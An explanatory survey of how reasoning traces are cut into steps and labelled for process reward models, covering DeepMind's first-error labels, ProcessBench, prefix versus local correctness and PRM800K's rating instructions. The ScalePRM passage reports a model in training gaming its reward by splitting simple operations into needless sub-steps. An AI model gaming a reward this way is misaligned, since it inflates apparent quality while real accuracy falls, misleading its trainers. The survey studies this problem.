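# Step segmentation and label schemas for grading chains of reasoning

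## What a step is and what its label can mean

Step-level grading means judging a language model's reasoning piece by piece, instead of judging only the final answer. Language models do better on hard problems when they first write out intermediate work, which researchers call a reasoning trace or a chain of thought. A step is a piece of the trace that gets one label, such as "correct" or "incorrect". Segmentation is the rule or procedure that cuts the trace into steps. A label schema is the set of labels a step can get, together with the rules for giving them. Most of the research so far is on mathematics. For example, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) treats a model's solution to a school word problem as a list of lines, with one step per line and the final number on the last line.

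Checking individual steps is useful because a solution can reach the right answer through wrong reasoning. In *PROCESSBENCH* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), annotators with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics looked for errors in solutions written by language models. Among solutions with a correct final answer, they found an error in 3.5% of those to grade-school problems and 51.8% of those to olympiad-level problems from a collection called Omni-MATH. The solutions came from open models available in 2024, so the rates for current models may differ. Uesato and colleagues had already pointed out that anyone with an answer key can discard wrong answers automatically, but this doesn't catch bad reasoning behind a right answer, which a student may then learn from.

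### Process reward models and critics

A verifier is any model that checks a solution. A common kind is the process reward model (PRM), which learns from step labels to score each step of a trace. OpenAI's PRM in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) reads the whole solution once and makes a prediction after the last token (a word or word fragment) of each step. A critic is a general language model prompted to find and explain errors in a trace. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) describes prompting a critic to judge the trace as a whole, identify the first wrong step, or judge a single step given the question and the steps before it.

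An outcome reward model is cruder than a PRM because it gives one score to the whole trace. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) defines a PRM as a function that takes a string of tokens and returns a list of pairs, each consisting of a piece of the string and a reward for that piece. An outcome reward model is the trivial case in which the list has one pair. The definition doesn't specify where one piece ends and the next begins, so someone has to decide that separately.

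One of the two main uses of step labels is training process reward models (PRMs). A PRM can pick the best of many solutions to the same problem. Lightman and colleagues did this by multiplying each solution's step scores together, which gives the model's estimate of the probability that every step is correct. Their PRM picked a solution with the right final answer for 78.2% of a test set of competition problems, more than either an outcome reward model or a majority vote among the solutions. A PRM can also supply rewards during reinforcement learning, where a model practises on problems and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

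The other use is testing, in which researchers compare a verifier's verdicts with human labels. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, warn that a PRM with high accuracy on a fixed test can still fail when it guides a search, because the search turns up mistakes unlike those in its training data.

### A small example

Here is an invented problem with a complete solution.

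> **Problem.** A box holds 12 pencils. Mia buys 4 boxes, gives away 15 pencils and shares the rest equally among 3 friends.
>
> **Trace.**
> (1) "I need the total number of pencils first."
> (2) "4 boxes of 12 is 46 pencils."
> (3) "Taking away 15 leaves 31."
> (4) "The rest goes to 3 friends, so I must divide by 3."
> (5) "Wait, 4 × 12 is 48, so 33 are left."
> (6) "33 ÷ 3 = 11, so each friend gets 11."

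The final answer is right and 4 × 12 = 46 is wrong, but everything else is open to argument. Step 3 subtracts correctly, since 46 − 15 is 31, but Mia never has 31 pencils left, so graders could disagree about whether the step is wrong. They could also disagree about whether the mistake affects step 4, which comes after it but uses no number from it, and whether step 5 repairs the mistake or it still counts against the solution. Someone who only wants to know how many pencils each friend gets would probably call the whole solution good, while someone who wants to train a model to multiply correctly the first time might hesitate.

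### Three decisions

Every project that grades steps has to decide where to cut the trace, which labels to allow, and what to do after an error.

How a solution is divided into steps affects what its labels can show. If steps 2 and 3 of the pencil solution were a single step, the slip and the subtraction would share a label, and the question of whether step 3 is wrong would not arise. Most projects divide solutions at line breaks, which models place inconsistently. When Zheng and colleagues prepared the ProcessBench solutions, they found some that broke into many short, logically incomplete fragments and others that packed several inferences into one long paragraph. Computer code is harder to divide because its parts nest inside one another. In their survey of PRMs, Zheng and colleagues note that a verdict after every line adds noise and breaks the context, while one verdict per function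 is too sparse to be much use. They think the field has no principled way to tell where a thought begins and ends. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) says that a PRM needs a clear definition of a step as well as reliable labels.

A model in training can also exploit the way solutions are divided into steps. One reward formula in *ScalePRM* (2025) gave 40% of the weight to the average correctness of the steps and 60% to a verdict on the whole solution. The model learned to break simple operations into needlessly many sub-steps. Extra correct steps raise the average, so a solution with one wrong step averages 75% if it has four steps and 95% if it has twenty. Training rewards rose steadily, but this formula produced the lowest test accuracy of those compared.

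The simplest schema has two labels, correct and incorrect. Others add a middle grade or name the type of error. Before choosing the number of labels, a designer has to decide which property of a step they track. Lee and Hockenmaier distinguish four. A step is grounded if it agrees with the facts in the question, and valid if it contains no error of inference or calculation. It is coherent if the earlier steps supply what it needs ("add 42" fails if no earlier step explains where 42 came from). It has utility if it helps to reach the right answer. This choice affects how to grade plans, such as steps 1 and 4 of the pencil solution. They contain no arithmetic to check, so a grader has to know whether "correct" means true, sensible or useful.

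Validity and utility are especially easy to confuse because the name PRM covers models of both. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, point out that some PRMs estimate the chance that a partial trace will end in the right answer, not whether the latest step is correct. A model that tends to catch its own mistakes can have a good chance of success right after making one. Lee and Hockenmaier conclude from published results that PRMs trained on utility labels are significantly worse at finding invalid steps than PRMs built on the same base model but trained on validity labels.

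After an error, the annotator can stop labeling, mark every later step as wrong, grade each later step on its own merits, or start marking steps as correct again once the model has fixed the mistake. Choosing among these options requires a more precise definition of "correct" for steps that follow a mistake.

### Prefix correctness and local correctness

Suppose x should be 3, but a model writes x = 2 and then 2x = 4. The second line follows the rules of algebra but uses a wrong value, so it is unclear whether to label it correct. Zheng and colleagues use this kind of mistake to explain why ProcessBench asks only for the earliest error. They write that the correctness of later steps becomes "ambiguous or debatable". Gadetsky and colleagues give the same reason for building their PRM around the first error.

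Naming two properties separately removes much of the ambiguity. A step has prefix correctness if everything up to and including it is correct. It has local correctness if it follows from what came before, even if what came before was wrong. The line 2x = 4 has local correctness but not prefix correctness. Uesato and colleagues label prefix correctness, marking whether "the steps so far are correct". Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, label local correctness and have a separate category for a step that is valid in itself but rests on an earlier wrong one. Such a step is an inherited error. The distinction is also useful outside mathematics. For example, the error categories in *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning* (2025) include a correct conclusion from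 false premises.

The two kinds of label do not hold the same amount of information. Write l₁, l₂ and so on for the local labels, with 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. On the strict reading, the prefix label of step t is the product

c_t = l₁ × l₂ × … × l_t

which stays at 1 until the first wrong step and is 0 from there on. So anyone who has the local labels can work out the prefix labels, but the reverse is impossible. If the first error in a nine-step solution is at step 3, the strict prefix labels of steps 4 to 9 are all 0 whatever those steps contain. Prefix labels are much cheaper, though. One judgement, the position of the first error, fixes all of them. For a local label the annotator has to accept a false premise for the sake of argument, work out which earlier lines the step depends on, and then check the inference.

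There is also a looser reading of prefix correctness, on which a mistake stops counting once the model has dealt with it. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, state it formally. After each step the reasoning is in a good state if it contains no unresolved error, and otherwise in a bad one. Each step t has a break probability α_t of turning a good state bad, and a repair probability β_t of turning a bad state good. If g_t is the probability that the state is good after step t, and g₀ = 1, then

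g_t = g_{t−1}(1 − α_t) + (1 − g_{t−1})β_t

Suppose a clear mistake has brought g down to 0.1, and the next step has a break probability of 0.05 and a repair probability of 0.9. Then g rises to 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.905. If repair were impossible, g would fall to 0.095. The strict reading is the special case in which every β_t is zero, so no mistake can be repaired. The formula then reduces to the product of the terms (1 − α_t), which has the same form as the solution score that Lightman's team used.

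On the looser reading, a step can fail locally and still arguably pass as a prefix. Suppose the model wrongly writes x = 2 and then, without comment, writes 2x = 6, which is true. The second line does not follow from the first, but the reasoning may be back on track. A schema also has to specify whether a silent correction counts as a repair.

### Why long traces need more from a schema

The strict reading loses little information when a solution is short. In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) argue that models which write short chains of thought do not reflect on their own work, so the steps after a mistake are likely to be wrong too. That leaves little worth labelling after the first error. It also supports Lightman and colleagues' view that, for such solutions, deciding whether a solution is correct amounts to finding its first mistake. The ProcessBench solutions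 are short, with averages of about five to nine steps.

The long chains of thought typical of reasoning models contain expressions of doubt, checks of calculations, abandoned approaches and fresh starts. For *The Shape of Overthinking*, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) collected 6,000 traces from Qwen3-8B, a small open reasoning model, on 60 problems from an American high-school competition. The traces averaged 8,743 words on the 2024 problems and 9,646 on the 2025 problems. When split at every line, the median trace had 330 segments for 2024 and 405 for 2025. Some of those lines, such as "Wait, wait, maybe my error is in the initial steps," assert hardly anything, so it is hard to say what "correct" would mean for them.

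Doubt is also common in traces that succeed. At a moderate threshold of severity, 93 to 96% of the traces that reached the right answer contained at least one backtrack, meaning a place where the model reconsidered or withdrew something. At a stricter threshold, 77 to 84% did. These figures are rough because the same small model did the labelling, and a model can backtrack from a line that was right. Still, an annotator who stops at the first error could leave most of a successful trace unread.

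Multiplying step scores also penalizes long traces. If a PRM gives every step a 99% chance of being correct, the product is 0.94 over six steps and about 0.02 over 400, so a long trace gets a very low score even if no step looks suspicious.

Yang and colleagues tested whether existing PRMs have trouble with self-correction. They compiled two sets of solutions with correct final answers, one in which every step was correct and one in which the model made mistakes and then corrected them. They then had three open PRMs judge whether the solutions were correct.

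| PRM | Accuracy, no errors | Accuracy, corrected errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| MathShepherd-PRM-7B | 0.79 | 0.27 |

Not all of this is necessarily a failure. A PRM that learned strict prefix correctness should flag any solution that contains a mistake, even a corrected one, but the test counts doing so as an error. This explanation fits MathShepherd, which fell furthest, less well, because its training labels estimate the chance of reaching the right answer, and all of these solutions reached it.

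## Marking only the first error: DeepMind's 2022 study and ProcessBench

In first-error annotation, someone reads a solution from the start and names the first wrong step, or says that there isn't one. This takes the least work of any way to label a solution's steps. DeepMind's 2022 study and ProcessBench both collect this judgement. The DeepMind researchers turned it into a label for every step, so that a PRM could learn from all of them. ProcessBench, a test set that Alibaba's Qwen team published in December 2024, records where the first error is and leaves the later steps unlabelled.

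### DeepMind's "major mistake"

Uesato and colleagues used GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, and treated each line of a solution as a step. Annotators saw the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution. They marked the first step that contained a "major mistake", if there was one.

A step counted as a major mistake if the information in it was incorrect, or if the model could no longer reach the correct solution "without undoing that step". The second condition catches steps that are true but lead away from the solution. Suppose a model working on the pencil problem has correctly found 48 pencils and then writes "48 + 15 = 63". The addition is right, but Mia gave the 15 pencils away, so a solution that builds on 63 will fail. A redundant line is not a major mistake, because it contains nothing false and doesn't need to be undone.

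The annotator's answer determined the label of every step. Steps before the first major mistake were labeled "correct", and the mistaken step and all later steps were labeled "incorrect". After cleaning, the dataset had 9,856 labels across 1,560 solutions to 530 problems, or about six labels per solution.

These are prefix labels on the strict reading, so a PRM trained on them predicts after each step whether the solution so far is free of major mistakes. The study's outcome reward model also made a prediction after every step, but in its training data each step was labeled by whether the final answer was right.

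In one experiment, the language model generated 96 candidates for each step of a solution, and the candidate with the highest PRM score was kept. While the solution is still correct, the highest-scoring candidate is the one least likely to introduce a mistake. After a mistake, though, the labels don't train the PRM to favor one continuation over another, because they mark every continuation as incorrect, even one that corrects the mistake.

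On GSM8K, the human step labels improved only modestly on outcome labels. Among selected solutions with correct final answers, annotators found mistakes in 3.5% of those chosen by the PRM, 4.4% of those chosen by the outcome reward model and 11.4% of those chosen by majority vote. The outcome reward model's predictions matched the human step labels more often (85% of steps) than the outcome labels it had trained on (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for the model than working out the answer internally. They warn that this may not hold where wrong reasoning often leads to right answers.

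### How far annotators agreed

When annotators mark only one position per solution, it is easy to measure whether two of them agree. The DeepMind team tested 91 candidates on solutions where three of the researchers had agreed on the first mistake, and accepted the 21 who got at least three out of four right. They later dropped four of these for disagreeing too often with the others, which removed 21% of the training data. The remaining annotators agreed on the first wrong step 92% of the time. That figure is slightly too high, because the researchers measured it on the same problems they had used to filter the annotators.

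Agreement was weaker on solutions with a correct final answer, where step labels are most useful. Two annotators agreed 87% of the time on whether such a solution contained any mistake. But most of these solutions have no mistakes, so two annotators who rarely mark one will usually agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was only 0.34, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Uesato and colleagues attribute the weaker agreement to the kinds of mistakes involved, since a solution with a wrong answer usually has one clear mistake, while a flaw in a solution with a correct answer can be subtle.

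The team at first also wanted annotators to correct the wrong step. They gave this up because they could not explain the task precisely enough. Some annotators, for example, stuck too closely to the reference solution when the model had taken a different but valid approach. The team also had no easy way to compute agreement between two corrections.

Splitting solutions at every new line caused a small problem. In one published example, the annotator marked a blank line before the final answer as the first wrong step, although the researchers considered the solution correct.

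### ProcessBench's task

ProcessBench contains 3,400 solutions by twelve open models. Of these, 400 are for GSM8K problems, and 1,000 each are for problems from the harder MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH collections. A verifier must return the number of the earliest wrong step, counting from 0, or −1 if every step is correct.

One case asks for a whole number n between 0 and 180 such that cos n° = cos 568°. Step 0 states that cosine repeats every 360°, and step 1 correctly reduces 568° to 208°. Step 2 uses the rule cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which lacks a minus sign, to get cos 208° = cos(−28°). Step 3 states that cos(−28°) = cos 28° because cosine is an even function. The label is 2 because step 2 contains the first error. Step 3 is true, but under DeepMind's rule it would be "incorrect" because step 2 is wrong. ProcessBench gives step 3 no label, because Zheng and colleagues consider the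 correctness of steps after an error debatable.

The annotators' guidelines describe four kinds of error:

- **Mathematical:** a wrong calculation, algebraic manipulation or use of a formula.
- **Logical:** an invalid deduction or an unwarranted assumption.
- **Conceptual:** a misunderstanding of a mathematical concept or of the problem.
- **Completeness:** a missing condition, constraint or justification that affects the validity of the solution.

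The list is not exhaustive, and annotators could rely on their own expertise. They did not have to record the type of error they found, because the researchers considered sorting errors by type intractable.

Completeness errors have no clear counterpart in DeepMind's definition. If a solution checks only two of three cases but still reaches the right answer, every statement in it may be true and no step needs to be undone. A DeepMind annotator could pass this solution, but a ProcessBench annotator should mark an error. This difference affects the measured rate of flawed reasoning behind right answers, which is low in GSM8K, higher in MATH (18.8%) and OlympiadBench (32.2%), and highest in Omni-MATH. Some of that increase may come from gaps in the argument, which are more of a problem in olympiad mathematics than in school arithmetic, but we can't tell how much because the labels don't include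 error types.

Whatever the mixture, the rates suggest that DeepMind's result with the outcome reward model depends on the problems being easy. If half of the solutions with right answers contain an error, as in Omni-MATH, the final answer is a poor substitute for step labels.

### How Zheng and colleagues cut the solutions again

The original double line breaks divided some ProcessBench solutions into tiny fragments and others into paragraphs with too many inferences, which makes the first wrong step harder to identify. A fragment can lack a complete claim to judge, and marking a paragraph with four inferences shows only roughly where the error is. Zheng and colleagues were concerned that annotators could not apply one standard to such different pieces.

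They therefore discarded the original layout by replacing every line break in a solution with a space. Then they asked a language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to insert double line breaks between logically complete steps without changing the content. The model still altered the content in fewer than 0.5% of the solutions, so the researchers removed every solution whose final answer had changed.

This filter misses changes within a solution that don't alter the answer. Such changes do little harm to the test, since annotators and verifiers are given the same altered text and the label still fits it. A bigger limitation is that the steps no longer have the original models' boundaries. A PRM that does well on ProcessBench may do worse on raw output, which contains the fragments and overloaded paragraphs that Zheng and colleagues removed.

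### Which solutions survived annotation

Three experts judged each solution. If they disagreed, a fourth and then a fifth joined, until three agreed. If three never agreed, the researchers discarded the solution. They also discarded the few solutions in which the experts found no error although the final answer was wrong. In all, they discarded about 30% of the solutions.

The experts hesitated when they did not know how to solve a problem themselves, so the researchers gave them reference solutions. Even then, they struggled to agree on difficult problems. Among the Omni-MATH solutions included in the test, the first three experts all agreed on 80.1% of the correct ones but only 47.8% of the flawed ones. The figures for GSM8K were 95.9% and 66.7%. Experts can disagree about a flawed solution in more ways because they must agree on where the error is as well as whether there is one.

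*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) separates these two sources of disagreement. In a trial on 18 traces, pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a trace contained an error, but only 43% of the time on the exact step, or 64% if answers one step apart counted as agreement. Annotators had specific instructions to find the earliest step that commits to a false claim, even if a later step did more to spoil the answer. The sample is small, but the gap is large, and it suggests that part of the difficulty is deciding where an error begins.

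ProcessBench avoids much of this by keeping only solutions on which three experts agreed, which makes its labels more reliable. But this also means it tests verifiers only on errors whose location people can agree on, and these are probably the easier ones. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the discarded solutions may include particularly challenging problems.

### The F1 score and results from 2026

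A verifier's score combines two accuracies. Let a be the share of flawed solutions for which it names exactly the right step, and b the share of correct solutions for which it returns −1. The score, which Zheng and colleagues call F1, is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a verifier cannot score well by accepting every solution or by flagging an error in every one. For example, an older mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, accepted 96.3% of the correct Omni-MATH solutions but located only 19.0% of the errors. Its F1 is 31.7, while the ordinary average of the two numbers is 57.7.

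A PRM gives each step a score, so its users have to choose a threshold to locate the first error. Gan and colleagues, for example, take the first step that scores below 0.5 as the error. Scores after that step don't affect the result, so a PRM trained on DeepMind's prefix labels and one that judges each step on its own merits can get the same benchmark score.

Three papers give more recent results. Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPRM*, tested commercial models as critics and small verifiers they had trained. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LSR-BEN*, compared critics with existing PRMs. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *GPRM*, trained a PRM that reads both the earlier and later steps before judging a step. The table shows selected scores, averaged over the four collections. The critics in the table reasoned before answering.

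| Verifier | Kind | F1 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | critic | 84.9 | Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | critic | 84.7 | Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | critic | 84.4 | Sun and colleagues |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on PRM800K | trained verifier | 83.0 | Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | critic | 81.0 | Sun and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | critic | 79.8 | Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues |
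| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | PRM | 78.3 | Sun and colleagues |
| GPRM-14B | PRM | 75.8 | Zhang and colleagues |

ProcessBench no longer separates strong verifiers from weak ones very well. After training on PRM800K, OpenAI's set of human step labels, the small 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B came within two points of Claude Fable 5.1 on ProcessBench. On IMO-GradingBench, where the task is to tell fully correct olympiad proofs from the rest and guessing gives 50, the same verifier scored 57.0 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 85.4.

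OpenAI's o1-mini also does surprisingly well for a model from 2024. Zhang and colleagues list it at 87.9, above every verifier in the table. Prompts and settings differ between the papers, so the comparison is not clean, but scores have risen little despite two years of rapid progress in mathematics. Part of the remaining gap may come from the labels, since experts often disagree about exactly where the first error occurs. Labeling standards also vary. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, for instance, note that their labels can differ from ProcessBench's when a step is true but has too little justification.

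F1 also doesn't show whether a verifier tends to flag a step too early or miss the error. Sun and colleagues measured both kinds of mistake on their own test set, LSR-Ben. On flawed solutions, GPT-5.5 with its thinking mode off named a step before the true first error 41.7% of the time and missed the error 18.1% of the time. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B named an earlier step 16.6% of the time and missed the error 56.7% of the time. Under the first-error format, an overcritical verifier that objects to an unstated assumption in step 2 gets no credit for also noticing the real mistake in step 5.

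### Adding a reason or a type

In *MR-GSM8K*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2023) had annotators explain the first error as well as locate it, because a verifier can identify the right step for the wrong reason. They collected about 3,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and variants of them, and split the solutions into steps at new lines. The solutions to ten problems were badly divided, so annotators had to split them again by hand. Under the annotation manual, as under DeepMind's definition, a redundant step doesn't count as an error if it doesn't prevent the right result.

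On this test, a model must judge whether the solution is correct, name the first wrong step and explain the error. Graders look at the explanation only if the model named the right step. In manual grading, GPT-4 found the right step in 823 of 1,573 flawed solutions and explained the error correctly in 677 of them. A Llama 2 model the researchers had trained for the task found the right step in 327 solutions but explained the error correctly in only 99. ProcessBench, which scores only the location of the error, would have given it credit for all 327. These models are old, and current ones may be better at explaining the errors they locate, but a location score doesn't measure that.

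The drawback is that someone has to grade the explanations. When GPT-4 Turbo graded them, it agreed with human graders 82% of the time and was more likely to accept a bad explanation than to reject a good one.

LSR-Ben, which extends first-error annotation to science and logic, asks annotators for the error's cause and type. Sun and colleagues cite the same difficulty with later steps as ProcessBench and split solutions into steps in a similar way, using Qwen3-32B to insert the breaks. The written causes helped settle disagreements. When the three annotators differed, each read the others' reasons and could change their answer or argue back, for up to two rounds. LSR-Ben discarded about 15% of solutions, half the rate of ProcessBench, but it required only two of the three annotators to agree.

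Error types reveal a weakness in PRMs that step numbers alone would not. The four best PRMs missed 67% of errors that came from false background knowledge, while the four best critics missed 29%. This matters to anyone who wants to use a PRM outside mathematics.

### Discarding everything after the first error

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, went further than ProcessBench and removed the steps after the first error from their data. To detect errors from a model's internal workings, they drew a graph for each step showing which internal features had influenced which others, and trained a classifier to predict from the graph whether the step was wrong.

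One of their examples is the expression *not ((False or (True and False)) or (True or False))*, which is false. In step 2, the model drops a pair of parentheses, so that *not* applies to only part of the expression. It then evaluates the altered expression correctly and gets "true". The calculations in the later steps are correct, but their results are wrong for the original expression. If these steps stayed in the data labeled "incorrect", the classifier would have to learn that correct calculations are a sign of error.

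The researchers also had evidence that people cannot label such steps consistently. Four of them labelled about 700 steps from arithmetic and true-or-false problems, with at least two people on each step. They agreed 87.3% of the time, with a kappa of 0.42. The great majority of disagreements were about steps that came after an error. This supports ProcessBench's argument, especially because the steps were so easy to check. The labellers are unlikely to have struggled with "True or False = True", so they probably differed over what "correct" meant.

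That suggests another remedy, which is to define "correct" more precisely. The language model that labelled the full dataset was asked whether operations were right and the reasoning sound, but its prompt did not explain how to treat a valid step that rests on an earlier mistake. With a rule for that case, the later steps might have been usable.

Truncation also makes incorrect steps scarce. If a ten-step solution goes wrong at step 4, DeepMind's rule gives three correct and seven incorrect labels, while truncation gives three correct and one incorrect. In Zhao and colleagues' finished data, only 1.2% of the arithmetic steps and 6.6% of the GSM8K steps were incorrect. Truncation is not the only cause, because the model they studied also had a low error rate per step.

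### What the missing labels would contain

DeepMind's rule, which counts every step after the first error as incorrect, makes it easy to fill in ProcessBench's missing labels. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) does this to compare a PRM's scores on correct and incorrect steps. The paper acknowledges that the rule may not match how reasoning really works, and attributes some of the overlap between the two sets of scores to this mismatch. A PRM that gave a high score to the true statement about cos(−28°) would look worse in this comparison, even though it had judged the statement correctly.

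Marking only the first error leaves many steps unlabelled. Many of the first errors in ProcessBench come early, in steps 0 to 3 for GSM8K and MATH and steps 1 to 5 for the harder collections, where flawed solutions average almost nine steps. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about sound recordings, also labels the steps after the first error. A later step that uses the earlier error as a premise counts as a propagated error and gets the same error type as the original mistake. A later step can be correct if it doesn't depend on the error, or if it corrects or abandons it. First-error labels cannot distinguish these cases or show that a solution contains a second, unrelated mistake.

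How much this matters depends on the purpose. Rejecting flawed solutions from a set of short, finished ones requires knowing only whether each contains an error. A tutor giving a student partial credit needs labels for the steps after the first error, as does anyone training a PRM to recognise a successful repair.

Even the first error can be hard to identify when a solution contains detours. Zhang and colleagues argue that a PRM given only the steps so far may label an odd but useful exploratory step as an error. Without access to later steps, their verifier found the first error in 49.2% of cases and marked the wrong step in 37.6%. With access, it marked the wrong step in 15.7%. DeepMind's and ProcessBench's annotators saw the whole solution, so their labels may draw on information that an ordinary PRM doesn't have when it judges a step. Supplying that information during a step-by-step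 search takes a lot of compute, because the model has to finish each candidate solution before the PRM can judge its next step.

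## Rating steps on three levels: PRM800K

In 2023 OpenAI released PRM800K, about 800,000 human labels for the steps of 75,000 solutions to competition problems. Like DeepMind's annotators, who looked for the first "major mistake", OpenAI's labellers usually stopped at a solution's first bad step. But they also labelled each earlier step as positive if it made progress, or neutral if it was correct but made none. Lee and Hockenmaier describe PRM800K as the most popular dataset for training PRMs on validity, and researchers were still training verifiers on it in 2026.

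### One step per line

All the solutions came from one generator, a version of GPT-4 that Lightman and colleagues had fine-tuned to write one step per line. To get training examples, they showed the model a few worked solutions, had it solve problems from the MATH collection, and kept the solutions with the right final answer. The fine-tuning was meant to teach the format, not new mathematics. Because the solutions were already divided into steps, the team didn't have to fix the step divisions before grading, as was later necessary for ProcessBench's solutions.

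The format affects what labellers can grade. The generator often states an operation on one line and carries it out on the next. In a published solution that simplifies tan 100° + 4 sin 100°, one line is a proposal to use a common denominator and the next is the resulting fraction. The first line has no calculation to check, so a labeller can only judge whether the proposal is sensible. Many lines in PRM800K are like this, and some are true but add very little to the solution.

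### Two definitions of neutral

Lightman and colleagues define their labels twice, and the definitions don't quite match. In the main text, a positive step is correct and reasonable, and a negative step is incorrect or unreasonable. A neutral step is ambiguous, such as one that is subtly misleading or a poor suggestion that is still technically valid. They allowed this label so they could decide later whether to treat ambiguous steps as good or bad.

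The appendix defines a step as neutral if it is appropriate in context, reasonable, correct and easy to verify. A positive step meets all these conditions and also makes progress towards the solution. All other steps are negative. Under this definition, a neutral step need not be ambiguous. For example, a line that repeats the question is clearly correct but clearly makes no progress.

Later researchers define the neutral label in different ways. Lee and Hockenmaier describe it as a way to defer the annotator's uncertainty in borderline cases. Xia, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy*, treat it as a correct step that makes no progress. OpenAI's instructions to its labellers are closer to the second definition. Under those instructions, positive and neutral steps differ mostly in utility, so the labels measure more than validity.

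### The instructions to labellers

In the instructions for the main phase of the project, the three ratings are great, okay and bad. A great step must be correct, verifiable, appropriate to the steps before it, and insightful.

"Verifiable" means that checking the step should take no more than about 30 seconds. Labellers could use a calculator or look up a theorem with a quick web search. If they needed paper and pencil, the step counted as bad because the model hadn't explained it well enough. A true statement can therefore get the lowest rating, so a negative label in PRM800K is not always evidence of a mistake. DeepMind's rule doesn't require steps to be verifiable in this sense.

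"Insightful" covers anything a smart person might reasonably try. An attempt can be rated "great" even if it leads nowhere, as long as this isn't obvious at the time. OpenAI wanted the model to learn to recover from attempts that don't work out. Under DeepMind's rule, the same attempt could count as a major mistake if the model had to undo it to reach the solution.

Okay steps are reasonable but add nothing. The instructions list restatements of the problem, encouragement such as "Good job!" and complaints that the problem is hard. A useful step can also become merely okay through repetition. Suppose the problem is to find the last digit of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, and the model lists powers of 2 one by one:

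- 2¹ = 2, ends in 2
- 2² = 4, ends in 4
- 2³ = 8, ends in 8
- 2⁴ = 16, ends in 6
- 2⁵ = 32, ends in 2

The first few lines are rated great because they reveal that the last digits follow the pattern 2, 4, 8, 6. Listing more powers delays the observation that the digits repeat, so labellers were to switch from great to okay somewhere between 2⁶ and 2¹⁰. Repetition that should obviously stop is rated bad. The same kind of true line can therefore get any of the three ratings, depending on how many came before it.

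Incomplete answers needed a rule of their own. The instructions use the equation x² + x = 0, whose solutions are 0 and −1:

| Step | Rating |
|---|---|
| Factors the left side, giving x(x + 1) = 0 | good |
| Divides by x, on the condition that x isn't 0, and gets x + 1 = 0 | good, or perhaps okay |
| Gives −1 as the final answer | bad |

The second line is true, though it leaves the reader wondering about x = 0. The last line is bad because the solution never considers that case. It isn't obvious which line should be marked bad for an omission, and here the instructions choose the line that presents the answer.

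A step can also be rated "great" for pointing out an earlier mistake that had gone unnoticed. This rule matters only when the labeller missed the mistake too, because a labeller who noticed it would already have stopped. PRM800K can therefore teach a PRM to accept a fresh start after an unproductive idea, but it should contain few examples of a model correcting an error.

The instructions leave some room for taste. The statement n! = 1 × 2 × … × n could be labelled great because recalling the definition is a first step, or okay because everyone knows it. Labellers could pick either and didn't have to be fully systematic about such cases. As Lightman and colleagues describe them, OpenAI's quality checks tested whether labellers caught bad steps. Researchers marked the steps in certain solutions that a labeller could reasonably call incorrect, and they admitted only labellers who agreed with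 their labels at least 75% of the time on 30 screening questions. The line between great and okay got less attention, so the positive and neutral labels are probably less consistent.

Labellers saw the correct final answer but no reference solution, because the team didn't want to bias them towards one method. DeepMind had seen this bias in some of its annotators.

### From alternative steps to whole solutions

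OpenAI collected the labels in two phases, which used the same three ratings in different ways.

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Material | several candidate steps at each point | whole solutions written in advance |
| After a negative rating | continue from a better candidate | stop |
| Share of the labels | about 5% | about 95% |
| Solutions that end correctly | 85.1% | 13.2% |
| Correct steps | 58.6% | 74.1% |

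In phase 1, labellers rated several candidates for the next step. The solution then continued from a randomly chosen positive candidate, or from a neutral one if none was positive. If every candidate was negative, the labeller could write a step by hand.

A step that added nothing could be labeled neutral, and the model could still continue from it. As a result, some solutions got stuck in one neutral step after another, which were reasonable but made, in the team's words, "frustratingly slow progress". Others kept producing negative steps and needed constant human help. The alternatives were also often repetitive.

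In phase 2 the generator wrote the whole solution first, so a rating could no longer influence what came next. Labellers rated the steps in order, stopping at the first negative one. Over ten rounds, the team selected wrong-answer solutions that its current PRM scored highly, and retrained the PRM between rounds. This selection is why so few phase 2 solutions reach the correct answer. The share of correct steps is still high, presumably because a convincing wrong solution has several good steps before its first bad one, and the labels stop there.

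### Why the labelling stops

Lightman and colleagues say they stopped labeling at the first incorrect step partly to make a fair comparison between training on step labels and training on outcomes. For a correct solution, both methods provide the same information, which is that every step is right. For a flawed one, both reveal that there is a mistake, and step labels also reveal where the first one is. Labeling later steps would have given step-level training a further advantage and made the comparison harder to interpret.

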